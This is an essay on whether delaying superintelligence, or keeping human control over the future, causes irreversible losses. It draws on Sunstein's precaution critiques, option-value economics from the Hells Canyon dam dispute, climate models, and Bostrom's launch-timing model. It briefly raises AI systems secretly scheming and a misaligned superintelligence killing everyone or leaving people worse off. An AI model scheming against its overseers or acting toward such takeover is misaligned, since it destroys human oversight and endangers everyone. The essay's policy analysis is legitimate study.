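# Whether delay and continued human control are themselves irreversible losses

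## The argument from reversibility and the objection to it

The argument from reversibility is that humanity should be cautious about letting artificial intelligence replace it in deciding how the long-term future goes, because humans who stay in charge can still hand control to AI systems later, whereas humans who give up control first may never be able to take it back. Critics answer that waiting also causes irreversible losses, because people die in the meantime, distant galaxies drift out of reach, and minds that would have existed never do.

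The dispute presupposes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A *hand-over* is the decision to let AI systems, rather than humans, control the long-term future, and *succession* is the resulting future under their control. A hand-over can be gradual and peaceful. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) imagines governments granting political rights to digital minds, which gradually come to outnumber people. He wants this only after the systems have met several conditions, including strong evidence that they are not secretly scheming and a record of good decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company.

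### The argument in premises

Someone who finds even this too hasty might argue as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows how good a future under AI successors would be.
2. Humans cannot undo a hand-over once they have made it.
3. Humans who keep control now can still give it up later.
4. So humans should keep control for now.

The first premise is a claim of ignorance, so even a person who thinks AI successors would probably govern better than we do can accept it, as long as she has real doubts. The conclusion also requires two assumptions that the premises don't include. Humans must learn something relevant while they wait, or they will face the same decision later with the same ignorance. The losses from waiting must also be small enough not to outweigh what they expect to learn.

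The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes a version of the argument in *The choice before us*, the closing chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He calls for hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at roughly the human level. He is more pessimistic than premise one requires. He notes that the last time humans shared the Earth with other minds that talked and made tools, those minds went extinct, at least partly because of us, and he finds it more than plausible that AI would replace us in turn. But he does not ask for a permanent ban. If people decide to go further, with strong safety guarantees and after a global dialogue, then "that option continues to be ours to pursue." This is premise three, which he asserts without defending. Aguirre also expects AI tools below the limit to do a great deal for medicine and research, so he would not accept that everything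 superintelligence might bring is lost in the meantime.

Premises two and three are both open to challenge. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that an early hand-over should include a legal process by which humans could take back control, and *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that AI systems would hand decisions back of their own accord. Humans have also sometimes locked in bad institutions for very long periods, which makes it less obvious that they would stay free to choose. Both premises are assumed here until the comparison of a hand-over now with waiting, where there is reason to loosen them. The objection is most interesting if they are true, because it holds that caution permanently destroys things even then.

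### What waiting is supposed to cost

*Delay* here means postponing superintelligence or a hand-over while intending to decide later. The most familiar loss attributed to delay is death. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies," because people are already dying of disease and aging, and superintelligence might develop cures. He therefore sees both building and delaying as risky. Other writers have compared developing superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease. She may die during the operation, but without it her small daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps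 adding up.

Delay is also said to waste cosmic resources. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), pointed out that a technologically advanced civilization could support a vast population of happy people across the accessible part of the universe, so each year of delay in getting there means fewer lives worth living. The accessible part is also shrinking, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of the *affectable universe*, the region that anything sent from here now could ever reach.

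Bentham's Bulldog expects nearly all future sentient beings to be digital, and thinks wise AI systems might use the resources of space to create enormous numbers of flourishing minds. He doubts humans would do this if they stayed in charge. If he is right, a late hand-over would prevent some of these minds from existing, and never handing over would prevent most of them.

These losses don't all result from the same decision. Cures for aging may require superintelligence, but it is unclear whether they require a hand-over. People could in principle use superintelligent systems as researchers and advisers while keeping the final say. So a critic who points to the people who would die during a delay has a stronger case against postponing superintelligence than against postponing a hand-over, unless she can also show that humans would fail to use superintelligence well or safely while they remained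 in charge.

### Risks on all sides

The objection adapts an old complaint about the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that call for protective action against serious or irreversible harm before the evidence is conclusive. Some of these rules are much stronger than others. The Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, says only that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread statement, from a 1998 meeting of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

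In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) accepts the weak rules but objects to a strong one. The strong rule requires governments to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too, so a rule against every risk forbids the regulation it demands, as well as every other course, including doing nothing.

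His example is arsenic in American drinking water. Under the old limit of 50 parts per billion, over 100 people might die each year in the worst case. A limit of 10 parts per billion would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. But expensive regulation may also kill people, by making them poorer and so less healthy. Low-end estimates put this effect at one death for every $7 million spent, which would mean nearly 30 deaths a year from the stricter limit. Sunstein does not vouch for that figure, and another estimate, of $50 million per death, would bring the number down to four. His argument doesn't depend on the exact number, because the strong rule applies wherever deaths are possible, and they are possible under both limits.

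Drug approval is a closer analogy to superintelligence. A regulator who insists on long trials protects patients from dangerous drugs, but other patients die while they wait for drugs that work. Bostrom's argument about aging has the same form, with everyone now alive as the patients.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein rejects the strong rule because it "leads in no direction at all." He argues that it seems to give advice because people apply it only to the risks they notice. They mind losses from the status quo more than forgone benefits, and they fear new dangers more than familiar ones. This should worry advocates of delay, since death from old age is among the most familiar dangers and a cure delayed by thirty years is a forgone benefit.

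Defenders of precaution think Sunstein has attacked a straw man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives their reply: Sunstein assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the harms of acting and of not acting are usually about equal, but most versions apply only to severe dangers, and case studies of past regulation suggest that these harms are seldom equal.

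Only half of this reply applies to AI. The harms that critics attribute to delay are severe by anyone's standard, so a severity threshold will not exclude them. The claim about balance still applies, but it requires an advocate of caution to show that the harms of handing over control are larger than those of waiting, or that they differ in some way that matters.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner's narrower version of the principle has a similar problem. Gardiner recommends the option with the best worst case, but only when we can't estimate the probabilities, the options we reject have realistic and unacceptable outcomes, and we care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The last condition might hold for a healthy twenty-year-old who has to wait a decade for superintelligence, but it could hardly hold for someone with terminal cancer.

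### Lost outcomes and closed choices

If there are permanent losses on both sides, it matters what "permanent" means. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, remarks that in one sense all losses are irreversible, because time is linear. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he never gets the afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, people don't have the oil when they otherwise would have. Some permanent losses, such as the loss of a wisdom tooth, also matter too little to need a special principle to protect against them.

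Everything anyone does loses something forever. The fact that handing over control is irreversible is therefore not enough to justify caution, and pointing out that waiting also causes permanent losses is a weak objection to it.

Sunstein adds that whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how we describe it. Suppose a government builds a highway in May. That decision is irreversible as a choice about how to use the land in May, but the government can still remove the highway later and use the land for something else.

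An *irreversible outcome* is a loss that nobody can undo, such as a death. A *narrowed option set* is a state in which choices that used to be open have permanently closed. Each can occur without the other. A woman who rents an apartment for a year while she decides whether to buy a house will never get the rent back, but at the end of the year she can still choose whether to buy. If she throws away the receipt for a new coat, she can no longer return the coat, but she has lost nothing else if it is warm and fits her well.

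Given premises two and three, people will certainly die during a delay, but the decision about a hand-over stays open. A hand-over certainly removes the chance to reconsider, though whether anything terrible follows depends on what the successors are like.

The comparison has limits, because delay can keep the decision about handing over control open while removing some of what that decision would affect. A woman who dies during the delay has no options left, even though humanity as a whole can still choose. The loss of a galaxy is also hard to classify. Humans can still decide whether to hand over control after it passes out of reach, but whoever ends up in control will have fewer resources.

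Sunstein makes his own distinction between conceptions of irreversibility. The first comes from environmental economics and concerns *option value*, the worth of keeping a choice available. Drawing on the economist Anthony Fisher, he says that reversible alternatives have extra value when costs and benefits are uncertain, people can expect to learn more about them over time, and at least one alternative is irreversible. Economists also use a refined form, *quasi-option value*, which is the extra worth of keeping a choice open because one expects to learn something before making it.

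His second conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns losses that are unique in kind. When a species of tiger dies out, neither money, a beach nor another species can replace it. Sunstein does not think this makes tigers infinitely valuable, since people trade such goods against others all the time. He admits that no particular policy follows from the second conception, only that we should bear in mind what sort of thing we are giving up.

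The first conception closely matches the narrowed option set, because the worry in both is losing the power to choose, whatever the choice would have been. It also fits the argument from reversibility. The uncertainty and the irreversible alternative come from premises one and two, and the reversible alternative comes from premise three. The argument also assumes, without stating it, Fisher's remaining condition, that people learn as time passes. Some defenders of precaution build this condition into the principle. Arcuri (2007), for example, in *Reconstructing Precaution, Deconstructing Misconceptions*, favors a mild version in which decisions are iterative and each round yields information for the next. A pause during which nobody studied AI successors would not meet the condition.

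The second conception covers only some irreversible outcomes. It fits a death well, since no other person replaces the one who died, but it doesn't fit lost rent, because one month's rent is as good as another's. Starlight that burns off unused is probably more like rent, unless one thinks each galaxy has a value of its own.

Even where option value applies, it does not always favor waiting, because the premium for keeping an option open can be too high. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes the precautionary approach as paying to "freeze the status quo" while new information comes in. In the case of AI, the status quo is one in which everybody eventually dies. Precautions can also close options. A company cannot recover the money it spends on cutting its greenhouse gas emissions, so some economists have used the value of flexibility to argue for smaller cuts now.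 With superintelligence, premise three rules out the corresponding worry that delay might close off a hand-over.

### Delay, refusal and whose losses count

The argument supports keeping humans in control *for now*, which means delay, but it does not support *permanent refusal*, in which humans never hand over control. The two can look alike for a long time. A treaty with no end date, for example, could serve either purpose. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose such a treaty, yet seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, after some very long delay.

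Critics also sometimes conflate delay with permanent refusal. "If nobody builds it, everyone dies" is a claim about never building superintelligence. A ten-year delay would lose the lives of those who die during it, which is dreadful, but not the lives of everyone now alive. Similarly, a delay would prevent some successors from existing, while a refusal would prevent nearly all of them. Bentham's Bulldog worries that steps to prevent a hand-over in the short term make it less likely that one ever happens. If so, the case against delay should include the losses from refusal, weighted by the probability that delay leads to refusal. But this is again a doubt about premise three.

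How much each loss counts also depends on a dispute in ethics. On the *person-affecting view*, only how things go for people who exist or will exist anyway matters. On the *impersonal view*, the good lives of people who exist only because of our choice count too. The deaths of people now alive count on both views. A successor who is never created is a loss only on the impersonal view, because there is no one for whom things went worse. On the person-affecting view, distant galaxies matter only so far as people who will exist anyway could use them, but most of the galaxies' alleged value lies in the new lives they could support.

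So a critic cannot just add the three losses together. If she takes the person-affecting view, she can give the deaths great weight, but she must drop the uncreated successors and most of the value of the galaxies. She can count all three on the impersonal view, but then she must also count the risk that a botched hand-over would prevent all the good lives that might have followed. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes the person-affecting view, finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and leaves the impersonal analysis for later work. His earlier *Astronomical Waste* concludes that standard utilitarians, who take the impersonal view, should put safety ahead of speed despite the enormous loss from delay, because it matters most to them that colonization eventually happens at all.

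## The Hells Canyon dam and climate policy

Much of the economics of keeping a choice open grew out of a dispute over damming Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, where the Snake River runs between Idaho and Oregon. Idaho Power, a private utility, finished the last of three dams there in 1967. By then other developers wanted another dam further downstream, at High Mountain Sheep. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) recounts how the federal Interior Department, a public power agency and a consortium of private utilities put forward competing plans. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such dams, chose the consortium. The Interior Department went to court, partly because it thought its own plan would protect migrating fish better.

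All three wanted a dam. In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the Supreme Court sent the case back and told the commission to consider whether any dam on that stretch would be in the public interest. As Bailey (2017) points out, the ruling held the project up only temporarily. The commission could still license a dam after reconsidering.

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified before the commission in 1969. His 1958 book with Otto Eckstein had compared rival dam plans for this stretch of river and treated the beauty of the wilderness as outside economics. By 1967 he had changed his mind and thought that if people would mind losing the canyon, their loss was a cost of the dam like any other, even if they never visited. He added that people who leave a canyon alone can still dam it later, but nobody can restore the landscape after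 flooding it.

### The canyon in dollars

In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) used the usual methods to value the dam at $2.9 million a year. For the untouched canyon, they multiplied visitor counts by rough prices per day, such as $5 for an angler and $25 for a big-game hunter. This gave $895,000 in the first year, so the comparison strongly favored the dam.

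But they expected the two values to move in opposite directions. A hydroelectric dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest way of generating the same power, and that saving shrinks as technology makes the alternative cheaper. Meanwhile, a growing and richer population wants more wilderness, which nobody can manufacture. In one of their middle cases, the value of visits to the canyon grows at first by about 15 percent a year, well above their 9 percent discount rate. Preserving the canyon would then need a first-year benefit of only about $80,000 to match the dam's lifetime value, and they estimated the benefit at eleven times that amount.

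The prices per day were partly guesswork, since nobody had systematically studied demand for the canyon. But there was a good deal of room for error. The required benefit never exceeds about $147,000 in the tabulated combinations of growth and discount rates.

Fisher and his coauthors also showed that irreversibility can justify restraint even when the future is known. If a developer foresees that she will soon want less development than she wants today, and she cannot undo what she builds, she should build less now, even where today's benefits exceed today's costs. They expected the dam's advantages to shrink every year relative to those of the canyon, so they concluded that it should be built immediately, if at all, and saw no case for waiting to decide.

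They based this conclusion on expected benefits. They acknowledged that unforeseen events, such as a reversal of the long fall in energy costs, could justify building later after all, but they put no value on being able to respond to such events.

### The value of learning first

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work published the same year, considered decisions in which one option is irreversible and more information is coming. They showed that a planner who treats such a decision as now or never, and compares only the average benefits, undervalues waiting.

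Suppose a dam would yield benefits worth 2 now. Later it will be worth either another 8 or, if the canyon turns out to be precious, −10, with even odds. The planner will learn which before the later period begins, but nobody can remove the dam once it is built.

| Choice | Now | Later, if the dam proves useful | Later, if the canyon proves precious | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 2 | 8 | −10 | 1 |
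| Never build | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, then choose | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

If the planner had to choose between building now and never building, she should build, since building has an expected total of 1 and never building has a total of 0. But if she waits, she will build only after good news, which gives her an even chance of 8 and an expected total of 4. Waiting is better on average, even if she is indifferent to risk, because it lets her avoid the loss of 10 while keeping her chance of the 8. Building now would be better only if the dam yielded more than 5 in the first period.

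Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the general result. Take a planner who has not built in the first period. If she will learn the facts before she chooses again, she can expect the average of whichever option turns out better each time. If she will learn nothing, she has to settle for whichever option is better on average. The quasi-option value is the difference:

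quasi-option value = E[max{leave, build}] − max{E[leave], E[build]}

Here "leave" and "build" stand for the later benefits of each option, and E means the average over all the possibilities. The difference is never negative, because a planner can always ignore what she learns. In the example it is 4 − 0 = 4. The 0 is what a planner who expected to learn nothing would get by leaving the canyon alone, which she would do because building has an average later value of −1.

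Fisher admits that replacing uncertain benefits with their averages before deciding may seem irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have done it. The Hells Canyon study is an example.

Fisher also argues that quasi-option value equals the option value in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, which is what a firm gains from being allowed to postpone an investment. The two values differ in the dam example. A planner who had to build now or never would build and get 1. Being allowed to wait raises this to 4, so Dixit and Pindyck's option value is 3. The quasi-option value is 4 because it measures what learning adds for someone who has already decided not to build yet. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, the value of learning given that one preserves, from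 Dixit and Pindyck's measure, the net value of preserving when one will learn. Fisher's proof of equivalence works only if a planner who could not learn would also have held off building.

The smaller number is more useful for deciding whether to wait, because it is how much the case for building now would have to improve. This is why the first-period yield has to rise from 2 to 5.

### When waiting also loses something for good

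Waiting already involves one irreversible loss in the example. If nobody builds the dam now, people permanently lose the 2 that it would have yielded in the first period. Flooding the canyon is also irreversible, but unlike that loss, it reduces the options available later. Waiting is still the better choice because what the planner learns is worth more than the certain loss of 2.

Waiting might also reduce the dam's value. Suppose the site deteriorates while the planner waits, so that a dam built later is worth 8 − L instead of 8. She still has an even chance of good news, so waiting is now worth (8 − L)/2. That is more than 1, the value of building now, as long as L is below 6. If L were 7, she should build immediately, even though she could not undo it and would have an even chance of regretting it badly.

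The planner suffers L only if the dam turns out to be worth building, so she counts only half of it in her calculation. If waiting caused a loss whatever she later learned, she would have to count all of it, and any additional loss above 3 would make waiting the worse choice.

Irreversible losses on both sides therefore leave a question of amounts, even when only one of the options closes off a choice.

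### Accumulating gases and sunk costs

The dam is an all-or-nothing choice, which makes the argument unusually simple. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when a planner can choose any level of development between none and full. Climate policy involves this kind of choice, because a government decides how much to cut emissions and can choose again later.

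Climate policy also risks irreversible losses whether a country acts or waits. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere and stay there a long time, so a country that emits too much now cannot quickly remove them. It also cannot recover what it has spent on cleaner power plants. The OECD makes the same point about other equipment that has only one use (fishing fleets are the usual example) and concludes that the costs of a policy can be as irreversible as the benefits it protects.

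Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, studies the tension between irreversible climate damage and irreversible spending on pollution control. A government that expects to learn more about the climate has a reason to stay flexible. It may want to cut emissions more today, in case the damage turns out to be irreversible, but it may also want to cut them less, in case the money it spends on equipment is wasted.

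Which of the two is stronger depends on the model. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, report that Kolstad's model requires a government to control at least as much pollution in the next period as in this one. In effect, the government cannot dismantle its controls, so it has a reason to install fewer, and precaution is not optimal. They also report Alistair and David Ulph's (1997) finding that, even in what the Ulphs call a textbook model of global warming, the irreversibility of emissions need not favor cutting them and in some situations favors emitting more.

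Part of the explanation is that an irreversible step reduces flexibility only if someone might later want to undo more of it than she can. This is very likely in the dam example, where the planner would want to remove the dam half the time. With emissions, the corresponding limit is that a country cannot emit less than zero. Gollier and colleagues doubt that this limit will often matter. They think that if people emit too much today, someone will usually have to make painful cuts later. Those cuts would be a serious burden, but they would still be possible.

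The same test applies to sunk money. A company that installs expensive equipment loses flexibility only if it might later wish it hadn't. If severe climate change were nearly certain, companies would have little reason to fear regretting the investment, so it would hardly matter that they could not recover the money.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001), Pindyck, who had worked out the investment theory with Dixit, models when to adopt a policy if adopting it involves sunk costs and failing to adopt it allows irreversible damage. Sunk costs are a reason to adopt the policy later, and irreversible damage is a reason to adopt it sooner. Which consideration is stronger depends on how large the sunk costs or the damage might be and how likely people are to regret them. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, similarly find that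 both an environmental threshold and an economic threshold should guide policy when both irreversibilities are present.

The amounts are hard to estimate. Pindyck (2006) notes in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that environmental damage is often far from proportional to its cause, so average damage is a poor guide to the damage from one more ton of pollution. Kolstad's answer can also reverse if the model includes a catastrophe that people could still avoid. The accumulation of greenhouse gases can then matter more than sunk investment.

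### Why better information can favor emitting more

A condition that the economist Larry Epstein published in 1980, and that Gollier and colleagues restate, gives a deeper reason why the result about the dam does not carry over directly to climate policy. The condition concerns how today's choice affects the future, and how that effect varies with what people will come to believe.

In the dam example, the prospect of learning increases the later loss from building now. If neither planner will learn anything, one who has built is worse off later by 1 than one who has waited, because the dam is worth −1 on average and the planner who waited would leave the canyon alone. If both will learn the truth, the loss depends on what they learn. If the dam proves useful, both end up with a dam, and building early does no later harm. If the canyon proves precious, the planner who built early is worse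 off by 10. The average loss with learning is therefore 5, which is why the first-period yield has to exceed 5 for building now to be worthwhile.

Epstein's condition generalizes this comparison. Let j(c, p) be the best value people can achieve later if they emit c today and come to hold beliefs p about the danger. Better information makes their later beliefs more spread out, because they will more often become confident that the danger is large or small. If the effect on j of emitting slightly more today is a concave function of p, spreading out the beliefs lowers the average effect, so any improvement in future information is a reason to emit less now, whereas if it is convex, better information is a reason to emit more. Often it is neither, and then whether better information favors emitting less or more depends on what people expect to learn.

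The condition holds for the dam because building it takes away all of the planner's later choice. Someone who emits carbon keeps most of her later choice, because she can emit a lot now, wait for the science, and cut back sharply if the findings are bad. Better science makes this strategy more attractive, since she will waste less effort on unnecessary cuts. Kolstad and the Ulphs found that Epstein's condition gives no clear answer when pollution accumulates.

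### When precaution is efficient

Gollier and colleagues look for conditions that determine whether people who expect better science should initially consume less of a good that may be toxic than people who face the same risk but expect worse science. In their model, people consume c₁ of the good in the first period and c₂ in the second. A fraction δ of the earlier consumption remains harmful, so total exposure is δc₁ + c₂. Each unit of exposure does damage x. Nobody knows x at first, but scientists learn something about it before the second period. After subtracting the damage, people are left with c₂ − x(δc₁ + c₂) in the second period.

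Learning more about the danger later has two opposite effects on how much people consume now. They will be able to adjust their later consumption to what they learn, which makes them better off on average and gives them less reason to sacrifice now. But their later consumption will also vary more depending on what they learn, and cautious people prepare for that uncertainty by consuming less now.

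For a standard class of preferences, the outcome depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a value of 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to somebody with twice as much to spend. Below 1 it is worth more than half as much, and above 1 less. Gollier and colleagues prove that better science is a reason to consume less now only when relative risk aversion is below 1. At exactly 1 it makes no difference, and above 1 it is a reason to consume more.

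They also give a broader condition in terms of *prudence*, which measures how strongly people save against future risks. Absolute prudence has to be at least twice absolute risk aversion, or −v‴/v″ ≥ −2v″/v′, where v is the utility of later consumption. The condition is enough when the risk is small or when the damage can take only two values. For risks in general, they find that it is enough only within one family of utility functions. Outside that family, one can always construct a case in which better information favors more caution and another in which it favors less.

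So far nothing in the model is strictly irreversible. Gollier and colleagues then add the constraint that second-period consumption cannot be negative, so that people cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. The same conditions still suffice for caution, and the constraint makes the best policy more cautious. In one of their simulations, relative risk aversion is 0.5 and each unit of exposure is equally likely to do damage of 0.8 or 1.15. As the expected information improves from nothing to a signal that shifts the odds to 70–30, the best level of early consumption falls from 10 to 4 without the constraint and from 10 to less than 2 with it.

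When relative risk aversion is 2 and there is no irreversibility constraint, better information raises early consumption. With the constraint, a little more information lowers early consumption at some points and raises it at others, because the irreversibility works against the other effects of learning.

This is not very encouraging for someone who wants to derive a precautionary principle from the prospect of scientific progress. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and economists would need a value of around 30 to explain the high returns on stocks. The value could be below 1, but these estimates don't justify assuming that it is. Gollier and Treich mention in *Precautionary principle* that ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles whose odds are unknown, might also support caution. This gives people who have that attitude a reason for caution,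 but the argument from learning was supposed to work without it.

These results concern only whether governments should cut emissions *more* today because they expect to know more later, which is true only in some cases. The damage governments already expect may justify large cuts regardless. An irreversible hand-over to AI looks more like the dam, since it would take away the later choice altogether, though a gradual hand-over that people could halt halfway would be closer to emissions.

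### What waiting requires

The argument for waiting also applies to other decisions when the people who wait learn something, can act on what they learn, and lose less by waiting than the learning is worth. The dam example shows how hard each of these conditions can be to meet.

So far the planner has learned the whole truth by waiting. Suppose instead that she commissions a study that might be wrong. If it is right 80 percent of the time, and she builds only when it favors the dam, waiting is worth 2.2 instead of 4, which is still more than the 1 she gets by building now. If the study is right two times in three, waiting is worth exactly 1, and if it is less reliable than that, she should build immediately. So waiting for research makes sense only if the research is good enough to change her decision, and to change it in the right direction fairly often.

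She also has to be free to act on what she learns. Suppose she will learn the whole truth but may be unable to get a license later, even if the dam proves useful. Waiting is then worth 4 times her chance of getting the license, so building now is better if that chance is below one in four. Waiting is also the worse choice if political pressure will force the dam through whatever she discovers, because its expected value is then −1 and she loses the first-period yield too.

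These weaknesses also reduce the loss that the planner can accept in order to wait. With perfect information, she could wait as long as the dam's later value fell by less than 6, but with the study that is right 80 percent of the time, the fall must be less than 3.

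## People who die while superintelligence is delayed

The planner at Hells Canyon could compare what she lost by waiting with what she expected to learn, because the example measured both in the same units. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to make the same comparison in years of human life. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. If superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, each day of delay would mean many thousands more deaths, and the question is how much safety the delay would add.

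He takes the person-affecting view and counts only the years that people now alive can expect. He leaves out digital minds, aliens and other matters he calls arcane. He treats the launch of superintelligence as a single event that either kills everyone at once or succeeds and gives everyone medicine that stops aging.

### Now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence today or never build it. Without it, Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With it, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying each year falls to that of a healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent, and stays there. Someone with that chance of dying can expect to live about another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching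 increases average remaining life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that people have already.

The 97 percent figure depends on the extra life being very long. If superintelligence gave people only 60 years instead of 40, they should accept a risk of at most one in three. The acceptable risk also falls if people care less about the distant parts of their own lives. Bostrom's standard discount rate, which he introduces for his later models, makes each year count 3 percent less than the year before. At that rate, an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18 present years and the long one about 33, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 percent to 44 percent.

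The calculation also assumes that nothing worse than death can happen. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment. But it might also leave people in a condition worse than death, in which case they should tolerate only a lower chance.

### How long to wait

People can delay launching superintelligence without giving it up forever. In Bostrom's timing model, researchers use the delay to make it safer, but some people die in the meantime.

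A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Let m₀ be the hazard of death before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one. Bostrom sets m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07 percent. The probability P that the launch kills everyone falls by a fixed proportion each year. With progress of 10 percent a year, for example, a risk of 50 percent becomes 45 percent after one year and 40.5 percent after two. A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are then

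E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

We can find the best launch date by asking whether one more year of waiting is worthwhile. During that year, a fraction m₀ of people die, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of living 1,400 years. Against this, the launch becomes safer for everyone else, who gain 1,400 years times the fall in P. They also get an extra year of ordinary life before the launch, which is worth m₁ × 1,400 years, since m₁ is 1/1,400. Dividing everything by 1,400, another year of waiting pays if

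annual fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

At a risk of 10 percent, the right-hand side is 2.25 − 0.07, or about 2.2 percentage points. So people should wait if researchers could reduce the risk from 10 percent to 7 percent within a year, but launch if they could only reduce it to 9 percent.

This agrees with the formula in Bostrom's appendix. If r is the continuous rate at which P declines, P falls by rP a year, and people should stop waiting when rP = m₀(1 − P) − m₁. Setting the derivative of E(t) to zero gives the same equation. Its solution is P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and from an initial risk p₀ it takes

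t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years to get there. If t* is negative, the best time to launch is now. The table gives the best delays according to this formula.

| Initial risk | No safety progress | 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
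| 50% | launch now | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | launch now | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 95% | launch now | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | never launch | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

The model favors the longest wait when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves quickly, a short wait gives people most of the benefit. If it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting and might as well launch while they are still alive. The model therefore favors launching at once even with a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, provided that the risk will never fall. A 5 percent chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 70 years, which is more than people could expect to live otherwise.

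Even the longer delays leave a good deal of risk. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50 percent and each year of progress cuts it by a tenth, people wait 9.4 years and then launch with the risk still at 19 percent.

### The hazard of death today

The figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies a much lower hazard than Bostrom's model uses. It comes to about 62 million deaths a year in a population of a little over 8 billion, or roughly 0.75 percent, which is less than a third of the model's 2.5 percent.

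The two figures differ because he assumes that a person's chance of dying is the same every year. For someone with an average of 40 years left, that chance would be 1 in 40, or 2.5 percent. But most people alive today are young or middle-aged, and most of them will die several decades from now. If everyone had a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, about 200 million people would die in the next year, and 8 percent of today's population would still be alive in a hundred years.

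This makes a large difference to short delays, because the condition for waiting another year uses only that year's hazard. If the risk, P, is 10 percent and the hazard is 0.75 percent, P has to fall by about 0.6 percentage points a year to justify waiting, rather than 2.2.

The gap closes as people age. Suppose, for illustration, that people now alive have a 0.75 percent annual chance of dying, and that this rises by about 0.063 percentage points each year. They would still have 40 years left on average, but their annual chance of dying would not reach 2.5 percent for 28 years. With an initial launch risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the best delay is then seven years instead of eight months. With an initial risk of 50 percent and the same progress, the best delay is 13 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch is about 12 percent instead of 19. With an initial risk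 of 5 percent and the same progress, launching at once is still best.

Assuming a constant death rate overstates the deaths from waiting a few years, by a factor of between three and four at the start. It understates the deaths from waiting longer once a delay has already lasted several decades, because most survivors of the original population are old by then.

The same condition shows how much individuals can disagree. A healthy twenty-year-old already has the risk of dying that Bostrom expects after a successful launch. On his assumptions, she loses nothing by waiting a year, so she should wait even if the launch isn't getting safer. But someone with a 10 percent chance of dying this year should wait only if P will fall from 10 percent to about 1 percent by next year.

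Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want superintelligence to be launched earlier, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He concludes that a government that gives extra weight to the interests of the worse off, as prioritarians recommend, should usually launch sooner than one that weighs everyone's interests equally.

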